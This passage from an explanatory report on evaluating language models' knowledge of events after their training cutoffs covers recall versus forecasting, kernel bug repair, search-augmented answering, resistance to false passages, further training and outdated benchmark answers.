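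But in the same results, that version of GPT-4 also had the highest score of any model, 43%, in July and August 2024, the last period tested. Its score had the most room to fall because it had known the most about the earlier period. A model that remembers almost nothing has almost no gap, so ranking models by smallest gap would put it first. Reports of a gap therefore need to include the scores from before and after the cutoff.

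### Remembering earnings and forecasting them

Li and colleagues measured recall and forecasting on the same material in the second part of their FinCutBench study. They asked models about the earnings per share (profit divided by number of shares) of 50 large US companies. In the recall task, the model received only the company and quarter and had to state the actual figure. An answer counted as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger.

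In the forecasting task, the model also received the results of the previous four quarters, the figure for the same quarter a year earlier, and the company's own commentary and guidance. All of this material dated from before the quarter began. The researchers measured the error as the difference between the forecast and the actual earnings, divided by the share price. As a control, they gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-72B, an older model whose training data covered neither period.

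The earlier results in this experiment became public between May and October 2025, before GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on FinCutBench begins to fall. The later results became public between July and October 2026, after accuracy has reached its low level.

| | Earlier results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, correct recall | 87.3% | 31.3% |
| Control, correct recall | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Sol, forecasting error as a share of the share price | 0.14% | 0.30% |
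| Control, forecasting error as a share of the share price | 0.19% | 0.36% |

Sol's recall fell by 56 points, 47 more than the control's. Its forecasting error more than doubled, but the control's nearly doubled too, and the error from simply repeating the previous year's figure rose from 0.27% to 0.45% of the share price. The later quarters were evidently harder to forecast. After subtracting the control's change, Sol's forecasting error had improved very slightly, by an amount well within the margin of error. Without a control, a tester might have concluded that Sol forecasts badly outside the period it knows.

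The experiment does not rule out a moderate loss, because the 95% interval for the change relative to the control includes an increase in Sol's error of up to about a quarter of its earlier level. Other measures gave mixed results. The share of Sol's forecasts that met the standard for correct recall fell by eight points more than the control's, which could be chance. Sol's accuracy in predicting whether earnings would rise or fall dropped from 88% to 80%, while the control's dropped from 88% to 64%.

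Sol could have "forecast" the earlier results from memory, but it does not seem to have done this much. Only 60% of its forecasts of those results met the recall standard, compared with 87% of its answers when it had to recall the figures. Adding the sentence "Do whatever it takes to give the most accurate answer" to the prompt raised the share for forecasts to 65%.

Among the three other models, recall fell from 51.7% to 25.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 points more than the control's. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B recalled fewer earnings to begin with, and their recall did not fall significantly more than the control's. Forecasting error did not rise significantly more than the control's for any of the four models. The forecasting task supplied the recent figures the models lacked, so the results suggest that a model can lose much of its recall and still reason about as well as before when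 given the facts.

### When memory looks like skill

Forecasting scores on events before the cutoff can still include recall. In another task, Li and colleagues had the same four models sort 30 shares and funds into groups by expected return each month. In the US market, the correlation between the models' rankings and the actual returns fell by 0.33 across the cutoff, relative to the control. In the Chinese market it fell by 0.05, which could be due to chance. The models may have remembered which American shares had risen. The evidence is thin, because three of the models had only three months of returns after the cutoff, and unusual market conditions could have caused the fall.

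*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a similar difference with forecasting questions. Every model with enough questions to compare was more accurate on those resolved before its cutoff, by 5 points (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 26 points (Claude Sonnet). The models' ranking on the full set of 208 questions also differed from their ranking on a set of 94 whose outcomes they could not have read about (rank correlation 0.53). Sets this small would produce some differences in ranking by chance, however.

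In such cases, the later score is the better measure of skill because recall can't contribute to it. The gap indicates how much the earlier score may have overstated the model's forecasting ability. It isn't evidence that this ability failed when the training data ended.

### Linux bugs fixed before and after the cutoff

Software repair allows a similar comparison on a harder task. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, collected 534 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An automated program found each bug by feeding the kernel unusual inputs until it crashed. A language model, working as an agent that could read and edit the code and test its changes, had to write a patch that stopped the crash.

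The researchers recorded whether each patch stopped the crash and whether it had the same structure and logic as the developers' own fix. The second measure is better at detecting recall, since a model that remembers the official fix is more likely to reproduce it. The researchers split the bugs by whether they were fixed before or after the end of January 2025, the published cutoff month for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Calculating from the percentages gives 218 bugs with earlier fixes and 316 with later ones.

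| | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro stopped the crash, one attempt | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro matched the developers' fix, one attempt | 15.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro stopped the crash at least once in ten attempts | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro matched the developers' fix at least once in ten attempts | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped the crash, average of three attempts | 67.9% | 61.8% |
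| Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the developers' fix, average of three attempts | 13.3% | 11.3% |

Huang and colleagues report an advantage of up to 25% for the earlier bugs. That figure is relative, since 33.0% is about a quarter more than 26.3%, but the difference is less than seven percentage points. With sets of this size, the margin of error is about eight points, so even the largest difference could be chance. Both models did better on the earlier bugs by every measure, which makes a small real difference plausible, but they were tested on the same bugs, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

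The two sets were similar in the ways the researchers checked. Of the 46 parts of the kernel with bugs in the earlier set, 38 also appear in the later one. Patches of one to five lines made up 42% of the developers' earlier fixes and 47% of the later ones. However, the full set starts with bugs reported in April 2024, so any bug fixed by January 2025 took less than ten months to fix, while the later set can include bugs that took longer. If bugs that developers fix quickly are also easier for a model, the earlier set would be easier even without any recall.

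Whatever the cause, the drop is small compared with the drops on news questions. The later fixes were not in Gemini 3 Pro's training data, but it still stopped 72% of the crashes on its first attempt. That figure overstates its success because some patches just skip the faulty code, but this problem affects both periods.

### New facts and unfamiliar problems

Gemini 3 Pro's training text did not include a bug from June 2025, but it did include similar bugs, a great deal of code and many bug fixes, so the model could apply what it had learned to the new bug. The same is true of a new theorem question, or of a new quarter of earnings when the model has the company's recent results. A model can't work out a new fact this way. For example, a model that knows every earlier World Cup final still can't work out who scored in the next one.

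A low score on emerging facts is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can solve new problems. Without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered only about a fifth of Zhang, McKeown and Muresan's questions about the news of late 2025. Yet the same model repaired most of the kernel crashes from that year, at least enough to stop the crash.

Success on new examples of a familiar kind of problem doesn't show that a model can handle an unfamiliar kind. A problem's date doesn't show which kind it is, since a puzzle published yesterday may need a method from an old textbook. To test a model on unfamiliar problems, a tester has to change what the model must do to solve them and supply all the facts it needs. Uddin and colleagues' test with invented deliveries comes closer to this design, since GPT-4o could read every relevant fact and still did far worse when the text gave only durations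 and some events overlapped.

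## Supplying the new facts by search or further training

A model can correctly answer questions about facts newer than its training data if it finds those facts through search, or if its developer trains it further on newer text. Well-known facts are a poor test of either method, because the model can already answer most questions about them.

Suppose a search program finds a useful page for 60% of questions, and the model answers the rest from memory. If the model can answer 95% of questions about popular facts from memory, it scores 98% on them with search. It can't answer any questions about emerging facts from memory, so it scores 60% on those. If the program found a useful page for 80% of questions, the score would rise by one point on popular facts and by twenty on emerging facts.

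*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* tested five commercial models. Without search, each got at least 98.5% of the general questions right, which left almost no room for improvement. On the questions from the news of November 2025, search raised Grok 4 Fast's accuracy from 24% to 83% and GPT-5 mini's from 37% to 83%.

### PopQA with retrieved passages

Search can also make answers about popular subjects worse. *When Not to Trust Language Models* ran PopQA a second time with one Wikipedia paragraph in front of each question, chosen by one of two search programs, BM25 or Contriever. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, given Contriever's paragraphs, beat GPT-3's davinci-003 answering without search.

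Contriever's paragraphs also raised davinci-003's own accuracy by seven points overall. This was the balance of a larger gain and a loss:

| davinci-003's answer | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

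On one question in ten, the model answered correctly from memory but wrongly when given a retrieved paragraph, usually because the search program had picked the wrong text. On popular subjects, the model did at least as well from memory alone as with the paragraph.

The researchers therefore proposed Adaptive Retrieval, which fetches a paragraph only for subjects whose page views are below a threshold. For each relation, they used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a set of practice questions. The best version combined Contriever with background passages that davinci-003 wrote itself, and reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best system that treated all questions alike. With BM25, the method fetched a paragraph for only 40% of davinci-003's questions, which made the model cheaper to run. Small models gained little from the method because they remembered so few facts that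 they almost always did better with the paragraph.

### Famous subjects whose facts have changed

Using a popularity threshold to decide when to search works if page views predict whether the model has learned the right answer, but page views don't predict whether that answer is still right. Lionel Messi's page is among the most read on Wikipedia, so a system with such a threshold would skip the search when asked which club he plays for. A model trained before his move in July 2023 would answer Paris Saint-Germain, and the many articles that linked him to that club would make the wrong answer more likely.

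PopQA could hardly expose this weakness, since most of its relations, such as father, place of birth and director, never change. The PopQA paper does acknowledge that popularity changes over time and that page views measure it imperfectly. In *EvoWiki*, the subjects of changed facts had more page views on average than the subjects of stable ones, so a page-view threshold would tend to skip the search where the model most needs it.

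A trigger based on the model's confidence has the same weakness, because a model that has learned a fact thoroughly stays confident in it after the fact changes. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, collected dated histories for 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners, and tried to predict which had changed since the cutoffs of six open models. Methods that look for uncertainty or signs of a wrong answer scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

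Elbadry and colleagues did better with a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations to recognise changed facts. It scored 0.80 to 0.93 on facts that were not in its training data. The models can't contain information about events after their training, so the classifier probably detects signs that a fact was likely to change. In a simulation that allowed checks on 20% of the answers, it identified 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a baseline based on how volatile such facts are.

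Testers and developers can't read the activations of most commercial models, but they can follow a cruder rule and search whenever the answer could have changed since the cutoff, even if the subject is famous. Searching for every question can backfire, because Piryani and colleagues found that added context improved answers to questions whose answers change but often harmed answers to stable ones.

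### Deciding when to search

Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, tested whether models can make this decision themselves. They started with 9,336 questions. Questions about new facts came from *RealTime QA*'s news quizzes of late 2023 and early 2024 and from FreshQA's fast-changing category, while those about rare facts came mainly from trivia and from PopQA subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month. GPT-4 tried every question without documents, and the researchers kept only the 1,271 where its answer shared no words with the correct one.

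The researchers then asked each model whether it needed to look up the answer. GPT-3.5 answered yes for 49.3% of the questions, and GPT-4 for 67.6% of a sample of 250. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, answered yes for 94.1%, but a model that always answered yes would score 100% on this set, so a high figure doesn't prove good judgement. The researchers collected another 1,514 easy questions to check whether models also answered yes when they didn't need to search. GPT-3.5 answered 20.8% of the questions correctly when it decided for itself whether to look up the answer, compared with 38.2% when it always received documents. The higher score is still modest, partly because some documents did not contain the answer.

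All the models were more likely to recognise the need to search when a question was about a new fact than when it was about a rare one. Questions about news often contain phrases such as "last week", which give the model a hint. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the hint by adding the current date to the instructions, which raised the average share of yes answers from 65.8% to 72.4%. Adding four example questions as well raised it to 80.6%.

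Some later products are much better at deciding when to search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Wording still influenced them, as they searched on 98 to 99% of the news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent" and on 77 to 82% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right in 38 of the 39 cases when it did. A low score with search switched on can therefore mean that the model didn't search, so testers should record every search.

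### FreshPrompt

*RetrievalQA* and PopQA gave models a few documents from a simple search program. *FreshLLMs* instead put Google's results into the prompt, using a method called FreshPrompt. FreshPrompt sends the question to Google unchanged and collects the ordinary results, the answer box, related questions, and answers from other websites. Each item keeps its source and date, and the list runs from oldest to newest, so the latest evidence is closest to the question. Five worked examples at the start of the prompt show the model how to reason from such a list to the most current answer.

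The table gives accuracy on FreshQA in 2023 under strict scoring.

| System | All | Never-changing | Fast-changing | False-premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's top result alone | 39.6% | 68.3% | 32.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 28.6% | 64.3% | 12.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 75.6% | 94.4% | 59.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.0% | 58.7% | 4.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 56.0% | 80.2% | 46.4% | 36.3% |

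GPT-4's score on fast-changing questions rose by 47 points but was still 35 points below its score on never-changing ones. An average over all the questions hides this gap. The amount of evidence mattered more than its order. GPT-4 got 61.4% right with one item of evidence and 77.6% with fifteen. Ordering the items randomly instead of by date lowered its score by only about two points.

The researchers also tried telling the models to check whether each question rested on a valid premise. GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-premise questions rose from 36.3% to 59.7%, but its accuracy on valid questions fell from 62.5% to 27.1% because it also rejected sound premises. GPT-4 gained about six points on false-premise questions and lost about three on valid ones.

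### Same-day news in six languages

By 2026, search had improved a great deal. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial systems with their own search tools on 14 days in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions from that day's BBC reports in each of six languages, 2,100 in all. Gemini 3 Flash also took the test and scored highest, with 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and the older GPT-4o mini (69.0%).

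The multiple-choice format raises these systems' scores. When Suzgun and colleagues asked the questions with and without answer options on one later day, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower without them. With search switched off, the models still chose correctly on 51 to 61% of the English-language questions, where chance is 20%, so clues and background knowledge helped a good deal. Search added another 31 to 46 points.

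Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the system had found no useful source. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC report in Hindi said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but systems answered from English sources that gave 10 to 12%. These two kinds of retrieval failure account for 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the right source accounts for 3.3%. All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so these shares are approximate. The language model in the system may also contribute to failed searches, because it words the query and chooses among the results.

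Accuracy was 79% on the Hindi questions and 89 to 91% on those in the other languages, a gap that a test built only from English news would not have shown. For Hindi questions, the systems cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely. The BBC's Hindi service also carries more local stories, which are harder to find.

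Small errors in a question lowered accuracy far more. The researchers took English-language news from four days and changed one detail in each question. For example, one report attributed a figure of 53% to the Center for Progressive Reform, and the altered question attributed it to the Heritage Foundation. The answer options included "Insufficient information to answer". Four systems that had scored 88 to 96% on the unaltered questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.

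GPT-5 detected only 36% of the false premises. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so detecting a false premise and answering correctly are partly separate skills. These figures come from 100 deliberately misleading questions per system, and ordinary users' mistakes may be easier to detect.

### True, false and uninformative passages

Search results can be wrong as well as missing. Lai and Huang (2026) measured how models handle this in *FutureBench*, using 3,629 English questions from TiEBe, the benchmark of world events by Almeida and colleagues. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the models tested on them, and 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs. For every question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three news-style passages of similar length. One supports the right answer,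 one supports a plausible false answer, and one doesn't settle the question.

The basic instructions told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if the two conflicted. The table shows how often five models gave the planted false answer after reading the false passage, and how often they answered correctly after reading the true one.

| Model | False answer, before cutoff | False answer, after cutoff | Right with true passage, before cutoff | Right with true passage, after cutoff |
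|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.9% | 82.0% |

GPT-5.1 gave false answers more than twice as often on the later events as on the earlier ones, although it used true passages almost as well. The false answers probably increased because the model had nothing to compare the false passage with. Without any passage, GPT-5.1 answered 4.6% of the later questions correctly and o4-mini 10.0%. Telling a model to prefer its own answer when it conflicts with the passage has no effect if the model has no answer.

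The older questions support this explanation. When GPT-5.1 had answered a question correctly without a passage, it adopted the false answer 33.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% when it hadn't. For o4-mini, the figures were 21.9% and 53.8%. GPT-5.1's 76.4% is still below its 92.0% on the later events. This may be because models know enough about an old event to doubt a false account even if they can't produce the answer. Lai and Huang also sorted the questions by a single attempt, so they may have misclassified some that the model knew.

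Accepting the passage isn't careless in itself, because the passages named no source and nothing in the question shows which version of a new event is true. A reader could only check by looking for a second report, which the test didn't allow.

Instructions can change the result when the model already knows the facts. Lai and Huang told the models to check whether the passage was reliable but to treat it as the main basis for the answer. On the older events, this raised o4-mini's rate of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%. It also reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained. Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the models to trust their own knowledge. With this prompt, each model recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the right answers it had lost with the checking prompt. But on 902 of the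 later questions, the warning reduced o4-mini's false answers only from 82.3% to 75.2%.

The experiment has two weaknesses, but neither could plausibly produce a difference of nearly 50 points. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, and no person checked the judgements, although GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample. Questions about recent events can also test old facts. For example, the answer to one question about an event of April 2026 is the office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022.

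Most open-book tests, including *OKBench*, supply only true articles, so a model that copies whatever it reads gets full marks. Adding a false passage for each question would test separately whether a model can read a passage and whether it can resist an error in one. The tester should report false answers for old and new facts separately, since an average would mostly reflect how many of each the test contains.

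### Training on the new facts

Further training puts new facts into the model's parameters, so it needs no search. In *EvoWiki*, this raised closed-book accuracy on new facts by only about six points. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) examined what a model learns from such training. Its benchmark, Knowledge Update Playground (KUP), contains one invented change for each of 1,000 real people, companies, places and other entities. The researchers had GPT-4o write five news articles about each change and mixed these with about 48 real articles per entity. They then trained Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Mistral (seven billion) on the whole collection.

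Direct questions name the entity and offer four statements about it. After standard training, and when prompted to recall relevant information first, Llama chose the new statement 41.5% of the time and Mistral 34.5%, up from 21.9% and 26.4% before training. When the old statement was among the options, these scores fell to 17.3% and 4.2%. The models chose the old statement 67.2% and 88.3% of the time, so training had added the new fact without replacing the old one.

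Indirect questions don't name the entity that changed. In one invented change, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gives up all private sponsorship. The matching question is which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, and a model that had learned the change should leave the festival out. After standard training, Llama's answers reflected the new fact in 0.5% of cases and Mistral's in 1.1%. More than 80% of answers still reflected the old fact.

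Li and Goyal tried two improvements. The first added rewritten versions of the invented articles to the training text. The second put something the model already knew about the entity in front of each article, so that the model would connect old and new. The second method raised the direct scores to 60.7% and 71.0%, but no method got above 3.0% on the indirect questions. There are only 60 indirect questions, all written by hand, and both models are small, so the result doesn't show that large models would fail as badly.

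With search, 93.0% of answers to the direct questions were correct, but only 16.8% of answers to the indirect ones were, probably because a question that never mentions the festival gives a search program little to match. When the researchers supplied the right passages, accuracy on the indirect questions rose to 69.6%, but 25.5% of the answers still reflected the old fact. Testing only direct questions will therefore overestimate how well both remedies work.

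### Damage to other facts

Further training can also make a model forget things it knew. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which facts are affected in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They measured a fact's popularity by how many other facts have the same answer, a count that correlated with Wikipedia page views.

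The researchers trained four open models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, to accept a false replacement for a known fact, such as Lyon as the capital of France. They then retested each model on questions it had answered correctly before, about facts up to five links away from the changed one. The models were more likely to start making errors on facts with popular answers than on facts with rare ones. Changing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors on nearby facts, though this pattern was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B and noisier for the other models. Similar names explained few of the errors, since about 90% of the affected pairs had names with little in common.

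This comparison includes only facts that the model already knew, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models hold rare facts less securely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share more of the model's internal pathways with other facts, so changing a popular fact disturbs more of the others. In the three models they examined, updates to popular facts changed the models' attention to neighbouring entities more than updates to rare facts did, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

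Making the model keep its original answers to a small set of popular questions while it learned the update reduced the damage. In one experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, the share of previously correct neighbours that turned wrong fell from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting rare facts instead reduced it only to 71.6%. These losses are probably so large partly because each model was trained on 150 questions and answers per false fact, in conflict with everything else it knew, whereas real news arrives with many consistent reports. The comparison between popular and rare facts is more informative than the absolute rates.

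Further training can look more successful than it was if it also makes the model forget popular facts. Suppose training raises accuracy on emerging facts from 10% to 20% and lowers accuracy on popular facts from 80% to 65%. The gap shrinks from 70 points to 45, but 15 points of that 25-point drop come from forgetting. Testers should therefore retest popular facts after any further training and report both scores along with the gap.

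## Keeping the questions new

Questions about emerging facts expire in two ways. First, developers train later models on text that reports those facts. On *LLMLagBench*'s questions about events of 2024, Claude 3 Opus, with a declared cutoff of August 2023, averaged 0.01 out of 2. Gemini 3 Pro, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.68 on the same questions because the facts were no longer emerging for it. Some emerging facts become popular ones. Ferran Torres's winning goal will appear in histories of the World Cup, so a model trained in 2027 will probably recall it easily.

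To reuse such a question for the later model, a tester can recount page views up to the new cutoff, check that the answer still holds, and then move the question to the old facts.

The second way is that the stored answer goes out of date, so a correct current answer counts as wrong. SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. This can happen only to facts that change, unlike the minute of Torres's goal. A question about a changing fact can avoid the problem by including a date, as in "Who held the men's World Cup on 1 August 2026?".

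### Outdated answers in five benchmarks

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how far five widely used benchmarks had gone out of date. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, and a search system looked up their current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. Eight models released between July 2023 and late 2024 then answered the questions. The researchers calculated three measures, all for time-sensitive questions only:

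- **Dataset Drift Score:** the share of questions whose stored answer differs from the current one.
- **Evaluation Misleading Rate:** the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer but the stored answer makes it count as wrong.
- **Temporal Alignment Gap:** a model's accuracy against the current answers minus its accuracy against the stored ones. A positive gap means that the benchmark understates what the model knows.

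The table gives the published drift scores and, calculated from them, the share of each whole benchmark that is outdated.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated, of the time-sensitive questions | Outdated, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
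| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The figures for BoolQ and Natural Questions are probably wrong, because they conflict with other results in the paper. GPT-4o mini's replies matched the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and the stored answer on 73.3%, so at least 51% of its replies matched both. A reply can match both only if the two answers agree, so at most 49% of the stored answers can be outdated.

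On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini's misleading rate was 24.1%. If only 24.2% of the answers were outdated, the model must have given the current answer to nearly every one of those questions, yet it did so for only 37.0% of the time-sensitive questions overall. Both suspect drift scores also match, to two decimal places, the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-14B, against the current answers. A copying error would explain this.

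The other drift scores may be somewhat too high because a wrong search result can make a valid stored answer look outdated. People checked 105 of the search system's answers and judged 89.5% of them accurate.

Outdated benchmark answers affect some models' scores more than others. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o mini's alignment gap was +15.6 points and Llama 3 8B's was −7.5. Since about a fifth of the benchmark is time-sensitive, the stored answers lower GPT-4o mini's overall score by about three points and raise Llama 3 8B's by about one and a half. A ranking based on the stored answers would favour the model with older knowledge.

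Supporting texts go out of date too. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and including it changed GPT-4o mini's alignment gap there from +4.4 points to −14.9. Testers who update the answers in an open-book set therefore also have to replace the documents.

### Updating answers or adding questions

FreshQA keeps the same questions and updates their answers. On the *FreshLLMs* project page, the maintainers promise updates "weekly or upon request" and keep the older versions available. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software projects, lists 54 versions from 26 February 2024 to 6 May 2025, close to one a week, with a break of almost seven weeks after 18 December 2024.

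Updating FreshQA's answers keeps them current but doesn't keep the questions new to models, because developers can train on questions that have been public for years. A model can also give the same reply in two tests and be right in the first but wrong in the second, because the accepted answer changed between versions. A FreshQA score therefore means little without the date of the version.

FinCutBench adds a new set of questions for each month and keeps the old ones. Li and colleagues prepare each set in the middle or later part of the following month. The answers rarely go out of date because each question covers a fixed period. Agencies do revise official statistics, though, so for US indicators the researchers use the figures available at the end of the question's month.

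Scores from different months are comparable only if the questions are also equally good. Three experts reviewed 126 questions based on financial research reports, drawn from January 2023, March 2025 and September 2026, and at least two approved each one. However, the older question sets are public too, so a later model could learn the questions as well as the facts.

*OKBench* lets testers decide when to generate a question set from the past day's news, such as when a new model appears. Those questions can't be in the model's training data if its developer has stopped training it. But two testers who run the software on different days get different questions, and even on the same day the language model that writes the questions may produce different ones. *OKBench* therefore asks anyone who reports a score to cite the set's version signature and share the questions. Sharing them is essential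 because the signature contains a random identifier instead of a code calculated from the questions, so testers can't use it to check whether someone has altered the file.

In each release of *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang and colleagues put questions about the latest two months of events in the test set and questions about the month before in a validation set, which developers use to check a model during training. Older questions become training data, so a model may have trained on the test questions of an earlier release. If it has, its score on those questions can't be compared with the scores other models got when the questions were new. A release costs about $700 to produce.

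### Which sets are up to date

| Set | Promised updates | Latest known content |
|---|---|---|
| RealTime QA | New questions every week | January 2024 |
| FreshQA | New answers every week | July 2025 |
| *LLMLagBench* | New questions "regularly" | October 2025 |
| LiveNewsBench | New questions every quarter | December 2025 |
| FinCutBench | New questions every month | September 2026 |

The date for FreshQA comes from a copy of the set in which one answer mentions Linda Yaccarino's resignation as head of X Corp. that month. FreshQA and LiveNewsBench may have newer versions. In August 2026, *LLMLagBench*'s leaderboard still had no questions about events after October 2025, although its maintainers had added newer models.

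Most of these sets are already too old to test recent models on emerging facts. For GPT-6 Astra, for example, facts can safely be treated as emerging only if they date from its release on 3 September 2026 or later. Of the sets in the table, only FinCutBench has questions that recent, and they cover only financial topics. A tester who wants questions about general news has to write them or generate them with software such as *OKBench*, then apply the checks for old facts and clues.

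### Comparing results over time

Lai and Huang, whose *FutureBench* tests how models handle true and false passages, note that questions from after one model's cutoff will predate a later model's. Their newer questions, the latest from April 2026, came after the cutoff of every model they tested but before GPT-6 Astra's.

They recommend running each new model on two sets of questions:

1. **A fixed set.** The tester reuses the same questions, answers and instructions, so that any change in the score comes from the model.
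2. **A new set.** The tester adds questions about recent events, written in the same way, to see how the model handles facts it has not learned.

The two scores should stay separate, because replacing old questions changes both the period covered and the difficulty. Suppose a 2025 model scores 30% on the new 2025 questions and its 2026 successor scores 30% on the new 2026 questions. Nothing seems to have changed, but the successor might score 70% on the 2025 questions, because its training data covers them.

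The tester should also run an older control model on both sets to check whether the new set is harder. An open model is best for this because the tester can keep a copy, while a company can change or withdraw a hosted model.

Lai and Huang also list what each release should preserve. Combined with the needs of a closed-book test, the record for each question and run should include:

- the question's identifier, exact wording and options
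- the date of the event and the date the answer became public
- the accepted answers, any outdated ones, and the period in which each was correct
- the model's exact version, its settings and instructions, and the date the tester accessed it
- the model's full replies and the judge's verdicts

If a tester records the period in which each answer was correct, they can mark each reply against the answer for the chosen date. If they also save the full replies, they can later correct an error in the stored answers and mark the replies again, even if the company has withdrawn the model.

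### Models with different cutoffs

A single score on a dated set partly measures how much of the period each model's training covered. *LLMLagBench*'s leaderboard ranks models by their average score on all questions from 2021 to 2025, which puts DeepSeek V3.1 ahead of Claude 3 Opus:

| Year of the events | Claude 3 Opus | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| 2022 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
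| 2023 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| 2024 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 2025 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **All questions** | **0.77** | **0.86** |

Claude 3 Opus did clearly better on events that both models' training covered, but DeepSeek V3.1 did better overall because its knowledge extends to mid-2024, about a year later than Claude 3 Opus's. If the questions had stopped at the end of 2022, Claude 3 Opus would have done better overall.

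The same problem arises with a set covering January to June 2026. Suppose it has 100 four-option questions for each month, and a tester gives it to model A, whose training data ends in December 2025, and model B, whose training data ends in April 2026. Model A recalls 80% of the facts from its training period and model B recalls 60%. Both choose an option at random on the remaining questions. To measure recall, the tester adds 600 questions about the first half of 2025.

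| Facts from | Model A | Model B | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 (added) | 85% | 70% | Recall of facts both could learn |
| January to April 2026 | 25% | 70% | Model B's later cutoff |
| May and June 2026 | 25% | 25% | Nothing, since both are guessing |
| **January to June 2026, unsplit** | **25%** | **55%** | **A mixture of the last two rows** |

On the unsplit set, model B leads by 30 points, although model A remembers more of what it could have learned. The lead also depends on which months the set covers. It would be 45 points with questions from January to April only, and it would disappear with questions from May and June only.

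In practice, model B's accuracy would probably fall gradually between January and April instead of staying at 70%. With a three-month safety margin after each cutoff, facts are safely new to model A from April 2026 and to model B from August, so no month in the set has facts that are safely new to both.

If model B came out at the end of May, the June questions would be new to both models. But with only 100 questions per model, a difference of less than about 12 points could be chance, so the tester would still need to collect more questions.

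Which questions to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. To compare how well the models search, the tester should use only questions about facts newer than both models' cutoffs. To compare post-cutoff gaps, the tester needs old and emerging facts at similar distances from each model's own cutoff. This requires different questions for each model, and a control model to check that the two sets are equally hard. The score on the full set is useful to someone choosing a model to answer questions about early 2026 without search, because model B's later cutoff is a real advantage for that use.
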